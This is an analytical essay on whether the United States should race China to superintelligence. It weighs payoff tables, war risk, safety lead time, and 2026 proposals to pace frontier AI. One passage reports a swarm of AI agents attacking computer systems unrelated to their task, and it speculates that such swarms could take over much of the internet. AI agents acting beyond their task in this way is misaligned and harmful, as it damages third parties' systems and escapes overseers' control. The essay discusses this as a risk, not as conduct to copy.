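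Their reasons for thinking a race dangerous are more persuasive than any particular payoff. They list several dangers besides misaligned AI, including misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving the control problem would remove only some of these. If there were five independent dangers, each with a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 14 per cent. If a race increased each danger's chance to 4 per cent, the total would be 18 per cent, about 4 points higher, which is enough to cancel the benefit of the race in the opening example.

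Racing would also make safety research less useful. Much of that research is meant to discover when a model is dangerous, which helps only if the developer is then willing to stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Legislation and public debate are even harder to speed up. Advocates of racing reply that researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them. That is true, but it is no reason to think they would need less time with each one.

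If a country's rival is certain to race, racing is the better choice in all four rows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what the country should do in that case, but they note that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, a race between the two countries could be worse than letting the rival win, in which case the country should hold back even though its rival will race.

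These payoffs all measure national interest. From an impartial point of view, a rival's victory is worth more than 0 unless it would be as bad as the worst outcome in the table. An American who values a future in which China wins at 0.80 should find it easier to hold back from racing than one who cares only about the United States.

### Do the reasons for racing also make it dangerous?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind an American race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. They argue that these assumptions imply the US should not race.

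A rival that understood it might go to war rather than wait. For the United States to race without a serious risk of war, they argue, one of three things would have to be true:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do. But then China probably isn't racing, so there is less reason for the United States to race.
- The United States can hide its progress. This is hard when the project needs enormous data centres.
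- China thinks it can win. But then the race is probably close, and the United States has no time to spare for safety.

The third point is the most awkward for people who hope to build a large lead and use it to work on safety, since a large lead would alarm China. However, American nuclear weapons might deter China from attacking even if it understood the threat. Rendall and colleagues think this deterrence would probably work unless the American AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

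The race would be dangerous even without a war. An AI that could defeat every army would be a disaster if its makers lost control of it, and to get that far ahead of all other AI systems, it would probably have to improve too fast for safety methods to keep up. If its makers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China. Katzke and Futerman consider this a threat to the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect, and it is the reason to worry that racing would make an American win less valuable.

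If each of these three dangers had an independent 15 per cent chance of ruining the project, a figure invented for illustration, the United States would have only a 61 per cent chance of avoiding all three. Whether racing is still justified depends on what would happen otherwise, which may also be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which racing is rational. In their example, the United States thinks its AI has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government that considered a Chinese victory as bad as extinction would go ahead.

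They propose reducing the 20 per cent through an agreement. They also treat the contest as a trust dilemma, but with a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a two-way race and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a country should hold back if the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine, so they think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to detect than other military uses of AI because it would need the very largest data centres. But they admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

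Besides war and loss of control, Rendall and colleagues point to a third risk, that the United States might lose the race. If American racing made China take superintelligence seriously, the United States would face a more determined rival with less reason to be careful.

### Could a lead buy time for safety?

The best argument for a large American lead is that it would allow the United States to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, says "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The United States could "cash in" some of its lead by doing extra safety work at the most dangerous stage, when AI is rapidly improving itself. It could then use its strong position to negotiate international safety rules. A country only a few weeks ahead could do neither.

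The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. When every team's capabilities are public, the leading team takes more precautions the further ahead it is, and takes every precaution if it is far enough ahead.

As another illustration of how much this could be worth, suppose the United States is nine months ahead and its catastrophe risk starts at 15 per cent but halves with every six months of extra safety work. China's risk stays at 15 per cent. The values are again 0.95 and 0.80, and the chance of winning depends on the remaining lead, as in the corrected version of the 2024 simulation.

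| Months of lead spent on safety | Chance that the US is first | Catastrophe risk if it is | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 15% | 0.779 |
| 3 | 69% | 11% | 0.797 |
| 6 | 60% | 7.5% | 0.799 |
| 9 | 50% | 5% | 0.790 |

The best choice is to spend more than half of the lead on safety, even though this makes a Chinese victory considerably more likely. A longer lead is also worth more to a country that spends it this way. Having nine months instead of four adds 0.019 if the United States spends none of the lead on safety, and 0.029 if it spends the best amount in each case.

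Many precautions would use up much less of the lead than this. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that safety rules would reduce the United States' lead only slightly, because the lead rests mainly on a tenfold advantage in computing power. If testing took 2 per cent of that computing power, for example, the advantage would still be 9.8-fold. On this view, a government that opposes safety rules while loosening chip controls gives up more of its lead than it protects.

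This is a strong case for wanting a lead but a weaker one for racing. A country can lengthen its lead by denying chips to its rival or protecting its own models from theft, and neither requires its companies to hurry. Such measures can still provoke the rival, but they don't reduce the time available for safety research at home.

The harder problem is whether the leading country would use its lead to make AI safer. If it wouldn't, the lead is worth much less than Aschenbrenner suggests. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American administration cares enough about losing control of AI to slow down. They also point out that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on China accepting American superintelligence without going to war, and then accepting American safety rules. And a government that had told the public for years that it must win might find it hard to announce a pause when it was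 close to winning.

### The turn towards pacing

In September 2026, the head of one of the leading AI companies called for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over much of the internet.

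Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this straight away.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

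The evaluators address the weakness that Fudenberg and Koh identified, which is that companies can't easily keep an agreement if each can hide its progress. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but that is longer than most estimates of the entire American lead. The United States could gain that much time without falling behind only if China slowed down too or the lead grew a lot. This helps explain why his essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, a request that Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

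According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Public anxiety was already high. Four days before the essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Mok 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

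Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, criticized the plan and sided with President Trump, who had responded to the debate by declaring that whoever wins AI, wins. China's commerce ministry also rejected the plan, calling it a Cold War script. The two objections are hard to reconcile, because China would presumably have welcomed a plan that favored it. But the ministry's reaction does suggest that asking China to cooperate while cutting off its chips may not work.

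Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A limit on speed would suit a company in that position. This is a good reason for a government or independent body to set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are unnecessary. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He also asks why Americans should expect to control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

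At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes another principle as a speed limit to prevent fully self-accelerating research. Amodei suggests that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

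Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This may be the first real case of a leading company giving up some of its lead, though a very small one. Forecasters at AI Futures Project calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's competitors carried on. For the same reason, the United States lost almost none of its lead over China. A pause by one company is therefore poor evidence about the drawbacks or benefits of a national slowdown.

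### Is there a race already?

The argument for racing is much weaker if China isn't racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing models that a country in a real arms race would have kept secret. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found that China was still not obviously talking or acting as if it meant to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race came almost entirely from people and organisations connected with the United States. Some of these organisations are technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation.

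Some evidence suggests that China and the United States are racing to be first. Soon after a public call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, the head of Alibaba announced a plan to develop it, with more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues. In the United States, a congressional commission has recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But Alibaba's plan doesn't necessarily reflect the Chinese government's aims, and the US government's decision to allow sales of H200 chips to China is hard to square with a determination to win whatever the consequences.

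Most likely, companies are racing one another for customers and investment, while the US and Chinese governments compete over AI without making superintelligence their main aim. A commercial race can still be dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites research by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues which found that an industry puts more of its resources into speed when it splits into more competing firms. The US government could reduce the pressure to move fast by regulating its own companies, without an agreement with China.

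A government that started a national race could also turn another country into a rival. In the opening example, China didn't respond, so racing raised the American chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. If China raced too and the American chance rose only to 60 per cent, racing would break even at 1.4 percentage points of added risk, down from about 4.
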